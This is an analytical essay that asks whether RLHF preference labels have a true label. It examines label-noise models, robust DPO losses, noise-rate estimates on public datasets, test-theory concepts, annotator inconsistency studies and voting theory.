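# Whether preference data has a true label against which noise can be defined

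## What does calling a preference label "noisy" assume?

Preference data records people's choices between answers, and developers use it to train chatbots. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, then records which answer is better. This recorded choice is the preference label. Developers collect hundreds of thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which gives a score to any single answer. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to write answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

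Researchers often describe some preference labels as noisy, flipped or mislabeled. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, attribute the noise to fatigue, inattention and "subjective bias". Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous". Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, describe annotations as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". These words mean different things. A label can be incorrect only if the other label would have been correct. An ambiguous pair may have no correct label, and two people who want different things can each report their preferences accurately. The mathematics of label noise covers only incorrect labels.

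### Scores and choices

Most of this work connects scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It makes the probability of choosing answer A over answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that A is chosen is about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. Training a reward model means searching for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

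The formula already allows labels to vary. In the example, 27 of every 100 labels go to the lower-scoring answer, and under the Bradley–Terry model those 27 are not errors.

### The label-noise model

Calling a recorded label an error also requires a correct label to compare it with. The label-noise model, which preference learning adopted from research on classification, assumes that each pair has a true label Y, the choice that would be correct. The recorded label equals Y unless something flips it, and the flip rate ε is the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of Y.

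In the simplest version, ε is one number for a whole dataset, while in the instance-dependent version it varies with the prompt and the answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the instance-dependent version and divides annotation into two stages. The annotator first labels according to "true human intention", and then some external factor, such as a distraction or malicious tampering, may flip the result. The paper estimates each pair's flip rate from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's implicit scores for the two answers.

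Chowdhury and colleagues draw the true label Y at random from the Bradley–Terry model, then flip some of the labels. Suppose 1,000 annotators judge the pair above, with a flip rate of 20%. About 731 of the true labels favor A and 269 favor B. Flipping one in five moves 146 labels from A to B and 54 from B to A, which leaves 639 recorded labels for A and 361 for B. Of the 361 labels for B, the lower-scoring answer, 215 are true and 146 are false, so on this account most of the labels that look like mistakes are correct.

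One could instead define Y as the higher-scoring answer. The true label would then depend only on the pair, and there would be a labeling function, a rule that assigns a true label to every prompt and pair of answers. All 361 labels for B would now count as errors. The thousand recorded labels are the same in both cases, but the flip rate is 20% on one definition of Y and 36% on the other. (The counts cannot settle the matter, since a score difference of about 0.57 and no flips at all would also produce 639 choices for A.)

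### Where the true label enters a training loss

Y's role is clearest in the robust loss that Chowdhury and colleagues derived for direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO has no separate reward model. It scores an answer by taking the ratio of the probability the chatbot now gives it to the probability the chatbot gave it before preference training, then scaling the logarithm of that ratio. DPO's loss for a single label, which training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice.

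The robust version adjusts this loss so that the effect of the flips cancels on average. Write ℓ(recorded) for the ordinary loss on the recorded choice, and ℓ(opposite) for the loss if the annotator had chosen the other answer. Then:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(recorded) − ε · ℓ(opposite)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the true label is A, the model currently gives A a probability of 0.8, and the flip rate is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.223 for a label of A and 1.609 for a label of B. The recorded label is A 80% of the time, and the robust loss is then (0.8 × 0.223 − 0.2 × 1.609) / 0.6, or −0.239. The recorded label is B the other 20% of the time, and the same formula with the two losses swapped gives 2.072. The weighted average of the two robust losses is 0.223, which equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

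In this calculation, the average recovers Y, and ε is the rate at which recorded labels differ from Y. The algorithm receives only the recorded labels, so someone has to supply a flip rate, and a flip rate is always relative to some Y. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows ε. In practice they tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. This requires a standard for what counts as best, and if the held-out data is more preference labels from the same source, we again have to ask whether there is a true label to measure them against.

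The loss depends heavily on the supplied flip rate. For one recorded choice of A, with the model's probability still at 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the flip rate is zero, −0.24 if it is 0.2, and −2.55 if it is 0.4. The annotator and the answers are the same in all three cases.

Higher flip rates also increase the number of labels needed for learning. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's error that grows with 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. At a flip rate of 0.4, 1/(1 − 2ε) is 5, so keeping the bound the same takes 25 times as many labels as it would with clean data. At 0.5 no number of labels is enough, and the theory requires ε to be below one half.

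Requiring a flip rate below one half is a large part of what the model assumes. If every true label were swapped for its opposite, a flip rate of 0.3 would become 0.7 and the recorded data would not change. The requirement rules out the swapped version by, in effect, assuming that annotators are right more often than they are wrong.

### Four stand-ins for the true label

Nobody observes Y directly, so researchers who want to report a flip rate, or test a correction for one, need a substitute for Y. That substitute is the reference standard that determines whether a label counts as right. Recent papers use existing labels, a trained model's predictions, a programmed reward, or a small set of trusted labels.

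Researchers most often treat the existing labels in a published dataset as correct, flip a known share of them, and check whether a method can recover the originals. Xu and colleagues did this with UltraFeedback, a large collection of scored chatbot answers. They first discarded pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. They then flipped up to 40% of the labels and tested on unflipped ones. With 40% flipped, a small model agreed with the test labels 51.9% of the time when trained with ordinary DPO and 70.8% when trained with their method.

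This is good evidence that the method can undo roughly the kind of corruption it was built for. The experimenters chose the 40% figure, though, so it measures nothing about annotators. If 10% of the original labels were already wrong by some further standard, independently flipping 20% of the labels would bring the total to 26%, but the reported noise rate would still be 20%. The filtering also removed in advance the close calls, where a correct answer is most doubtful. On UltraFeedback, the "human intention" that the method recovers is a language model's rating, because the dataset's scores come from GPT-4.

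Rates derived from a trained model's predictions look more like measurements. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding suspect labels, on five public datasets. It normally compares each recorded label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that example, and flags the label if the classifier confidently predicts a different one.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Samples | Flagged | Share flagged |
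|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |

Pan and colleagues call these figures estimated noise ratios, but they measure how often the labels disagree with a classifier. Wrong labels raise this rate, as do a weak classifier, closely matched responses, and labels that depend on information the classifier does not receive.

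The last of these may explain part of the gap between the top two rows and the rest. The paper's method scores answers one at a time instead of in pairs. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, has 160,800 comparisons in its training set, exactly half the number of samples in the table. This suggests that each comparison was entered as two answers, one marked good and one bad. But "chosen" only means that an annotator preferred the answer to the other one in the pair. An annotator can rightly choose a mediocre answer over a terrible one, or reject an excellent answer for a slightly better one. A classifier that looks at single answers would have trouble with both cases, even if every annotator had chosen perfectly. This problem does not arise in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels come from ratings of individual answers.

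A low rate of flagged labels is evidence that the labels are predictable, not that they are correct. If annotators reliably preferred confident falsehoods, a classifier would learn that pattern and flag very few labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail where noise imitates a systematic pattern. They still cite the three low rates as grounds for treating the labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as ground truth, and then artificially flip those labels for their main experiments. The existing labels are therefore treated as Y because a classifier could predict them easily.

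The reference model can also be the chatbot being trained. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the chatbot's current preferences to divide each pair's weight among three states: clean, flipped, and tied. The tied state departs from the usual scheme by allowing for pairs where training should not strongly favor either response. The method assigned 26.5% of its total weight to "flipped" when the experimenters corrupted 5% of the pairs, and 47.0% when they corrupted 30%.

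Some of the excess may reflect errors already in the data. Some may arise because the method compares each pair with a running average, so a pair on which the model mildly agrees with the label can count as evidence against the label. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as a ground-truth audit of the dataset. That warning seems right, and it also applies to the Cleanlab figures.

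In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human comparisons of short clips from Adroit, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot hand manipulates objects such as a pen. The tasks' designers had programmed the simulator to compute a reward for every movement, and the human choice contradicted that reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset (pen-human) and 55% in another (pen-cloned). These percentages measure disagreement between annotators and designers, but Yang and colleagues conclude that the human annotations are exceptionally noisy, and they blame label quality for limiting their method's performance.

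The remaining option is to trust a small set of labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Cleanlab estimates with the same first author, notes that flip rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone. It therefore treats a few labels as clean and uses them to estimate flip rates for the rest.

Suppose, to simplify, that 62% of the recorded labels for some kind of prompt are favorable, while 70% of the auditors' trusted labels are. If flips are equally likely in both directions, a flip rate of 20% accounts for the difference, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If different auditors had found 80% favorable, the flip rate for the same recorded labels would be 30%, so the rate measures how far the recorded labels are from the auditors' labels.

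Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining the trusted labels through expert audits or repeated annotation. The two could well disagree, since repeated annotation gives the majority's view and an expert auditor can overrule it. Their experiments used neither. The researchers set aside 5% of the original labels, called them clean, and flipped some of the others, so the method still uses existing labels as the stand-in for Y.

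### What an error rate above one half means

The Adroit figures of 55% and 60% are worse than coin tossing. An annotator who tossed a fair coin would contradict any fixed reference half the time. Fatigue and inattention make an annotator's choices more random, so they push the rate toward 50% but cannot push it past that.

Chance could explain a small excess. In a sample of 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 55% would be unremarkable and 60% would be borderline. In a sample of 1,000, either result would be very unlikely by chance. If the excess is real, the labels carry information about the programmed reward but tend to disagree with it, so reversing every pen-human label would match the reward 60% of the time.

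That leaves a few explanations. Somebody may have stored the labels the wrong way round, or the annotators may have responded to something negatively correlated with the programmed reward in these clips. If the reward accumulates for every moment that the pen is near its target position, a clip in which the pen rests there would earn more than one in which the hand skillfully rotates it from a bad starting position. A person asked which clip shows better manipulation could reasonably pick the second. That choice would not be a mistake, because the person would be judging skill, while the reward measures time near the target.

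The same paper offers some further evidence, though it is hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues trained controllers with the human labels and scored them by how much of the programmed reward they collected. Their controllers scored 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned, while a rival method, LiRE, scored 4.5 and 14.4 with human labels. One would not expect the higher scores from labels that were simply wrong 60% of the time. In the paper's test on a simulated four-legged robot, every preference-based method performed worse as the rate of artificially flipped labels approached 50%.

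The human labels may be more useful than the contradiction rate suggests, but they may also have contributed little to the scores. The pen datasets belong to D4RL, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues mostly avoided because methods can learn good behavior from its recorded movements even when the reward is wrong. The scores therefore cannot show that the annotators were right, but they are evidence against treating the 60% as a simple rate of human error.

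The choice of reference has practical consequences. With ε at 0.6, the robust DPO formula (used outside its permitted range) gives three times the loss on the opposite choice minus twice the loss on the recorded one, so it trains the model toward the option the annotator rejected. The instance-dependent method of Xu and colleagues does the same by design: a pair with an estimated flip rate of 0.5 has no influence, and above 0.5 the direction of training reverses. An engineer who took the programmed reward as Y would regard this reversal as correcting the data, but one who wanted the robot to move as people prefer would be discarding the only relevant evidence.

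### Existence, source and learnability

Anyone who calls a label noisy takes a position on whether a true label exists, what determines it, and whether anyone can learn it from data. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Pan and colleagues give an example in *CleanRM* for which all three are easy. The instruction is to reschedule something to 10 AM, and one answer keeps that time while the other changes it to 2 PM. There is a correct choice, the instruction fixes it, and a model could learn it from a few examples. In a contrasting example, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance. They grant that neither quality is universally more important, then suppose that the true preference favors the practical answer. That could be so for a particular user or under a particular company's policy, but then the user or policy fixes the label,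 and a different user or policy could fix it the other way.

A true label can also exist without being learnable. One of two suggested treatments for a rash may be the one that would have worked, but if nobody follows up with the patient, the dataset contains no information about which. A model can also learn to predict labels that aren't true. For example, if annotators were paid to pick whichever answer comes first in alphabetical order, a model could learn to predict their choices almost perfectly. Cleanlab would then flag almost none of these labels, even though they would contain no information about which answer was better.

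## Can one annotator's answers be noisy if there is no true label?

Suppose an annotator compares two answers on Monday and chooses A, then sees the same pair on Thursday and chooses B. We can conclude that one of the choices was a mistake only if the pair has a true label that stayed the same between the two days. Without such a label, we can still measure how often an annotator's choices change, but we can't infer from a change that either choice was wrong.

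### Scatter and bias

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, uses a shooting range to explain the difference between bias and scatter. One team's shots land close together but to one side of the bullseye, which is bias. Another team's shots land all over the target, which is scatter, or what the book calls noise. From the back of the target, where no bullseye is visible, we can still see how widely the shots are spread, but not whether they are off to one side.

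The same holds for ratings. If an annotator scores the same answer 60, 70 and 80 on three occasions, the scores have an average of 70 and a standard deviation of about 8, whatever the right score is. The bias is 70 minus the right score, so it is undefined if there is no right score.

Kahneman and colleagues want to study judgments whose true answer is "unknown or even unknowable", but an unknown answer still exists. In one of their examples, software developers estimated the completion time of the same task on two separate days, and the estimates differed by 71% on average. The task will take a particular amount of time, so at least one of two different estimates must be wrong. If an annotator chooses differently between the same two chatbot answers on two occasions, that doesn't imply that either choice is wrong. John Kay's *Book Review* (2021) points out that the shooting metaphor in *Noise*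 depends on the assumption that decision problems have correct answers which fallible people miss. *Noise* exempts matters of taste, such as film reviews, where variety is welcome. Choosing between chatbot answers is probably like estimating a completion time for some prompts and like reviewing a film for others.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence of how much a person's preference labels vary. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where only one answer drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with only 29 slight preferences, chance could easily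 account for that gap. The scale also allowed "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie.

Participants with very different preferences could produce the same 68%. If all the changes were reversals, the figure could come from participants who favored one answer in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, since they would choose that answer twice 64% of the time and the other answer twice 4% of the time. It could also come from participants who had firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. Repeating each pair once cannot distinguish these possibilities, but repeating it several times could.

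Other judgments about the same sort of material seem more repeatable. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later saw 24 of the pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. The researchers also mixed in pairs of identical answers, for which the maximum rating is correct by definition, and annotators gave it 46 times out of 48. The other two ratings can be identified as errors without repeating the question.

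### The true score in classical test theory

Psychologists have a concept that looks like a solution. Classical test theory, which Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out in its standard form in 1968, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

We observe only the score X, not the true score T or the error E. Brennan (2021) explains that most treatments define T as the expected value of X over replications of the measurement, so E has an expected value of zero.

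In classical test theory, a person's true score is defined as the average of their answers, although the name suggests a fact about the person that the answers measure imperfectly. The idea came from astronomy, where a planet has a position and astronomers assumed that their measurement errors averaged out to zero. A misaligned telescope, for example, could make that assumption false. In classical test theory, however, the errors average out to zero by definition, so a constant bias becomes part of the true score.

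An example adapted from Lord and Novick shows how a true score can differ from the condition being tested for. Suppose a test for Alzheimer's disease comes back positive for 80% of the people who have it. If we score a positive result as 1 and a negative result as 0, a patient with the disease has a true score of 0.8, even though the correct result for that patient is 1.

The replications are also imaginary, because real people remember their earlier answers, get tired and change their minds. Lord and Novick borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, in which we ask a Mr. Brown whether he favors the United Nations, wipe his memory, and ask again many times. His true score is the proportion of favorable answers. Mr. Brown is unsure how he feels, and the theory doesn't require him to have a settled opinion.

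Suppose an annotator would choose A in 75% of these imaginary replications. If we score A as 1 and B as 0, the true score is 0.75. Every recorded label then contains some error (+0.25 for A and −0.75 for B), even when it records the annotator's usual choice. To get a true label, we have to add a rule, such as counting the annotator's more likely choice as correct.

Under that rule, the annotator's flip rate is 25%. The rule also keeps every annotator's flip rate at or below one half, which nearly guarantees the assumption Chowdhury and colleagues needed for their robust loss. This limit holds even for an annotator who usually prefers confident falsehoods, because the rule would count the times they chose the truth as errors.

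### Which repetitions count

The definition of a true score does not specify what counts as repeating the measurement. We could ask the annotator the same question an hour later, or a reworded version next month. Lee Cronbach and colleagues built generalizability theory around this choice. Shavelson and Webb (1981) explain in *Generalizability Theory* that any single answer is one of many that would have served the investigator's purpose equally well. The investigator decides which answers belong in that set, called the universe, and the ideal measurement is the person's average over it. Generalizability theorists call this average a universe score instead of a true score, because a different universe can give a different average.

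Suppose an annotator rates a pair from 0 (B is much better) to 100 (A is much better), with 50 meaning no preference. The annotator answers two versions of the question on two days.

| Question | Monday | Thursday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Which answer would you rather receive? | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Average | 75 | 45 | 60 |

The rating of 20 on Thursday amounts to a choice of B. Whether it is an error depends on what we average over.

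| Answers in the universe | Universe score | Error in the rating of 20 | Is B the right label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions, both days | 60 | −40 | No |
| Both questions, Thursday only | 45 | −25 | Yes |
| "Rather receive" only, both days | 40 | −20 | Yes |
| "Rather receive" only, Thursday only | 20 | 0 | Yes |

If we treat these four ratings as the whole universe, their variance is 650. The wording contributes 400, the day contributes 225, and particular combinations of the two contribute 25. An investigator who cares about both questions and regards them as interchangeable would count the 400 as error, but one who cares only about which answer people would rather receive would not.

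*Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains that, in generalizability theory, a condition of measurement is random if we could exchange the versions we used for others like them, and fixed if we used every version we want to generalize to. We cannot tell from the data which description fits. An annotator may think a list of exercises is the more helpful answer and still prefer to receive sympathy. If so, they answered two different questions correctly, and the average of 60 doesn't answer either of them.

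The choice can matter a great deal. Shavelson and Webb describe a study in which two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety. The variance between survivors was 1.84. Differences between the interviewers that changed from survivor to survivor added almost as much variance, 1.82. For one rater and one interviewer, the generalizability coefficient, which would be 1 if there were no error, was 0.33. If we only wanted to know what one particular interviewer would find, the 1.82 would count as signal, and the coefficient would rise to 0.66.

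### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

So far we have assumed that the annotator has some tendency worth averaging. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted this for many survey respondents. In 1964 he reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated. This suggested that many of them had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

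In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people chose one bet over another but then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Typically they chose a good chance of a small prize and put the higher price on a small chance of a large one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

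A reversal like this can happen without any scatter in the answers. Someone could choose the safer bet every time and still price the riskier bet higher every time. Similarly, an annotator could consistently choose answer A in a direct comparison but give answer B a higher rating out of 100. The contradiction would appear only when we compared the two methods, and repeating the questions wouldn't tell us which method gave the true label.

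One reply is that none of this is a problem for training, because an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. The Bradley–Terry model can represent that preference as a score difference of about 1.1, which doesn't require any of the labels to be errors.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, accepts this reply for many constructed preferences. It objects that the reply doesn't separate these from non-attitudes, or from choices that depend on things a chatbot shouldn't learn, such as the order of the answers. If A comes first in 75% of the comparisons, an annotator with no preference who always picks the first answer will choose A 75% of the time, and the labels will look just like those from a weak preference for A.

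Balancing the order would bring that annotator's rate down to 50%, so non-attitudes of this kind would dilute the data without pushing the scores in either direction. Wording is harder to balance because nobody has agreed on a list of ways to ask which answer is better, or on how often each should appear. The reply therefore seems right, but a 75% tendency describes a person under a particular mix of conditions that somebody has to choose.

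### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and rate the answers. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rate how harmful various prompts are. Both datasets use scales of roughly 0 to 100 instead of pairwise choices, and in both, some people rated similar things more than once.

The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms. As a robustness check, they applied the same thresholds to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs and found that 54.9% were inconsistent.

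These rates probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 also had identical answers, and giving different answers different ratings is not inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which counts as consistent under the paper's detailed classification.

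The other three PluriHarms pairs are more informative because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair to be equivalent. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. The 16.7% figure still depends on one researcher's judgment that the wordings are interchangeable.

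The clearest cases are exact repetitions. One PRISM participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It's hard to think of a settled preference that would explain this. PRISM participants often rated several chatbots' replies side by side, so the ratings may partly reflect the other replies on the screen. Even so, any one of these ratings is nearly useless as a measure of what the participant thought of the greeting.

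Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases like this, in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were the same but the ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Another four looked like confusion about the task, such as a rating of 47 for an answer that only repeated the prompt, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled view.

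The 57% is a share of 44 cases that the authors had already selected for being inconsistent, so it is not an estimate of how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The authors also classified the cases themselves, typically calling a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference about the content. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, ended up in that category. They take this pattern as support for their scheme, but they had classified the cases partly by type of content. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look identical in the data.

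The paper reports that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. It uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't require anyone to rate the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped each annotator's ratings by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the variance within a theme to the variance in random groups of the same annotator's ratings. An annotator who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons will look consistent. One who gives 10 to a history question about weapons and 90 to a request to build a weapon will look inconsistent, but may just be reading more carefully.

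It is also unclear how much of the 18.6% comes from removing inconsistent people. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the majority label flipped for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be about 11%, and the 18.6% may combine both counts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. The flips therefore seem to reflect differences between people as much as scatter in any one person's answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

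### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. For four of those pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants did not point out the swap in 182 of 200 trials (91%).

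In one trial, a participant picked an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

Language models, with some manual checking, sorted the explanations by which answer they seemed to describe. The explanation matched the swapped answer in 21% of the trials and the participant's original choice in 34.5%. In another 35.5% it was too vague to tell, and in the remaining 9% the participant had noticed the swap. 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, though many of them still accepted most of their swapped answers.

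This is good evidence that an annotator's explanation can be a poor guide to why they made a choice, or even to which choice they made. A developer who checked labels by asking annotators for their reasons would sometimes get fluent reasons for the wrong answer. But explanations matched the original choice more often than the swapped one, which suggests that participants retained some of their original preference.

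The experiment is much weaker evidence about whether the choices were stable, because nobody chose again. The participant who preferred the Venus answer might pick it every time and still defend the other answer when told it was theirs, while someone else might catch every swap and choose differently the next day. Wu leaves the stability of repeated choices to future research. The 91% is not a flip rate either, since participants chose before the swap and an ordinary annotation platform would have stored the original label. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices. Those suggest that interference can change preferences, but choices could still be fairly stable without it.

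### What repetition can establish

Asking the same person a question again shows how well their first label predicts their next one, which helps in judging a reward model. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the choices in which participants had called one answer much better, and participants repeated such choices 73.9% of the time. Some of the model's apparent mistakes are probably disagreements with labels that the participants would not have given again.

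Asking an annotator the same question repeatedly can also reduce scatter, even without a true label. If an annotator has an 80% tendency to choose A, one label will match that tendency 80% of the time, while the majority of three independent labels will match it about 90% of the time. If we vary the order or the wording between repetitions, we can also learn what the choice depends on. In each case we get a better estimate of what this annotator would usually choose under the conditions we picked, but we don't learn whether they should choose it or would still choose it after reflection.

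Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency is not sufficient for validity, since an annotator can apply an idiosyncratic standard very reliably. Suppose an annotator always chooses the longer answer. If we repeated the comparison a week later, swapped the positions of the answers, reworded the question or changed the topic, they would still choose the longer one. In classical test theory, their true score would be a certain choice of the longer answer, with no error, and averaging over more days and wordings would not change this. A developer who wanted concise answers could still call every label for a longer answer biased, while the annotator could say that they like detail.

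Filtering annotators for consistency could even make the preference data worse. Suppose half of a company's annotators always choose the longer answer, while the other half weigh accuracy against clarity and repeat their choices 70% of the time. If the company keeps only annotators who repeat at least 80% of their choices, it will remove everyone who weighed accuracy against clarity, and its reward model will learn to score answers by length.

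## When annotators disagree, must one of them be wrong?

Suppose 100 annotators each compare the same two answers once, and 70 of them choose A. A may be the better answer, and the other 30 failed to notice. Or 70 people may have preferred A and 30 preferred B, and all of them reported their preferences accurately. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same score difference in both cases, about 0.85.

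Agreement rates also don't show whether annotators are making errors or want different things. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators on pairwise choices at about 65%. We would see that rate if every pair had a true label and each annotator independently matched it 77% of the time, or if, on every pair, 77% of people wanted one answer and 23% wanted the other.

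### Shared rankings and varied tastes

Both ways of reading a choice probability have a long history. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to explain why one person judges the same two things, such as lifted weights or handwriting samples, differently on different occasions. He supposed that a person's impression of each sample varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around its usual value, and that the person chooses whichever sample seems better at the time. In the simplest version of the law, a 70% rate of choosing A puts A's usual value about 0.74 standard deviations above B's. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula from the axiom that a person's odds of choosing A over B do not depend on what else is on offer.

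Thurstone recognized that applying his law to a group required a further assumption. He thought it was probably safe for judgments of weight but less certain for judgments of handwriting, where people's prejudices about certain features could leave the group "split in some curious way". Annotators who disagree over the length or tone of a chatbot's answer may be split in this way. Even so, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928) applied the law to a group of people who each gave one judgment per pair. Someone with an unusual preference among nationalities does not seem to have misperceived anything.

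In Access Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls noticing in the 1960s that if tastes vary, self-interest will lead some people to one option and others to another. A choice probability is then the share of people whose tastes fall on one side of a tipping point. McFadden's team used this idea to forecast demand for BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. They predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, and in 1975 it carried 6.2%. Differences in taste can explain why a small minority of commuters chose BART, without assuming that they made a mistake.

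McFadden borrowed his mathematics partly from Thurstone and Luce, and under one assumption about how tastes vary, his model gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. We therefore can't tell from the formula whether annotators disagree because some of them are wrong or because their tastes differ.

The stories can also be combined. McFadden and Train's *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* averages the logistic formula over a distribution of tastes and proves that the result can approximate any model in which people maximize a partly random utility. In our example, 72% of people might score A 3 points above B, while 28% score B 3 points above A. Each person would then choose their favorite 95% of the time, and about 70% of labels would go to A. Of every 30 labels for B, about 27 would come from people who generally prefer B and 3 from people who prefer A.

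Reward models usually don't account for annotators' differing tastes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of RLHF, points out that the standard preference model assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism. A common extension lets some annotators be more erratic than others by giving each a "rationality" parameter, which multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores. But as long as the parameter is positive, every annotator still leans toward the same answer, so the extension can't represent annotators who want different things.

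### Votes as evidence and votes as claims

Voting theorists face the same choice. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. A vote may be a noisy estimate of which candidate really is better, so that voting pools evidence, or it may express what the voter wants, so that voting finds a compromise.

The Marquis de Condorcet developed the evidence view in the 18th century. His jury theorem assumes that each voter independently has a better than even chance of picking the correct option. If that chance is 60%, the majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three voters and 98% with 101.

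What a minority vote means depends on whether votes are evidence or claims. Suppose they are evidence, each annotator is right 60% of the time, and we begin with no idea which answer is correct. If 7 out of 10 choose A, A is about five times as likely as B to be correct. If 70 out of 100 choose A, A is about 11 million times as likely, although the proportion is the same. The 30 dissenters are then almost certainly wrong, and collecting more labels in the same proportion only makes us surer of it. If votes are claims, more labels in that proportion make us surer that about 30% of people want B, and the case for taking those people into account gets no weaker.

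According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one assumption built into RLHF is the evidence view, that aggregating the judgments of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. The jury theorem can't justify that assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Even where a correct answer exists, annotators who share a misconception are not independent, and a large majority of them may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes Condorcet's conclusions as controversial, and some later theorems imply that very large groups remain fallible.

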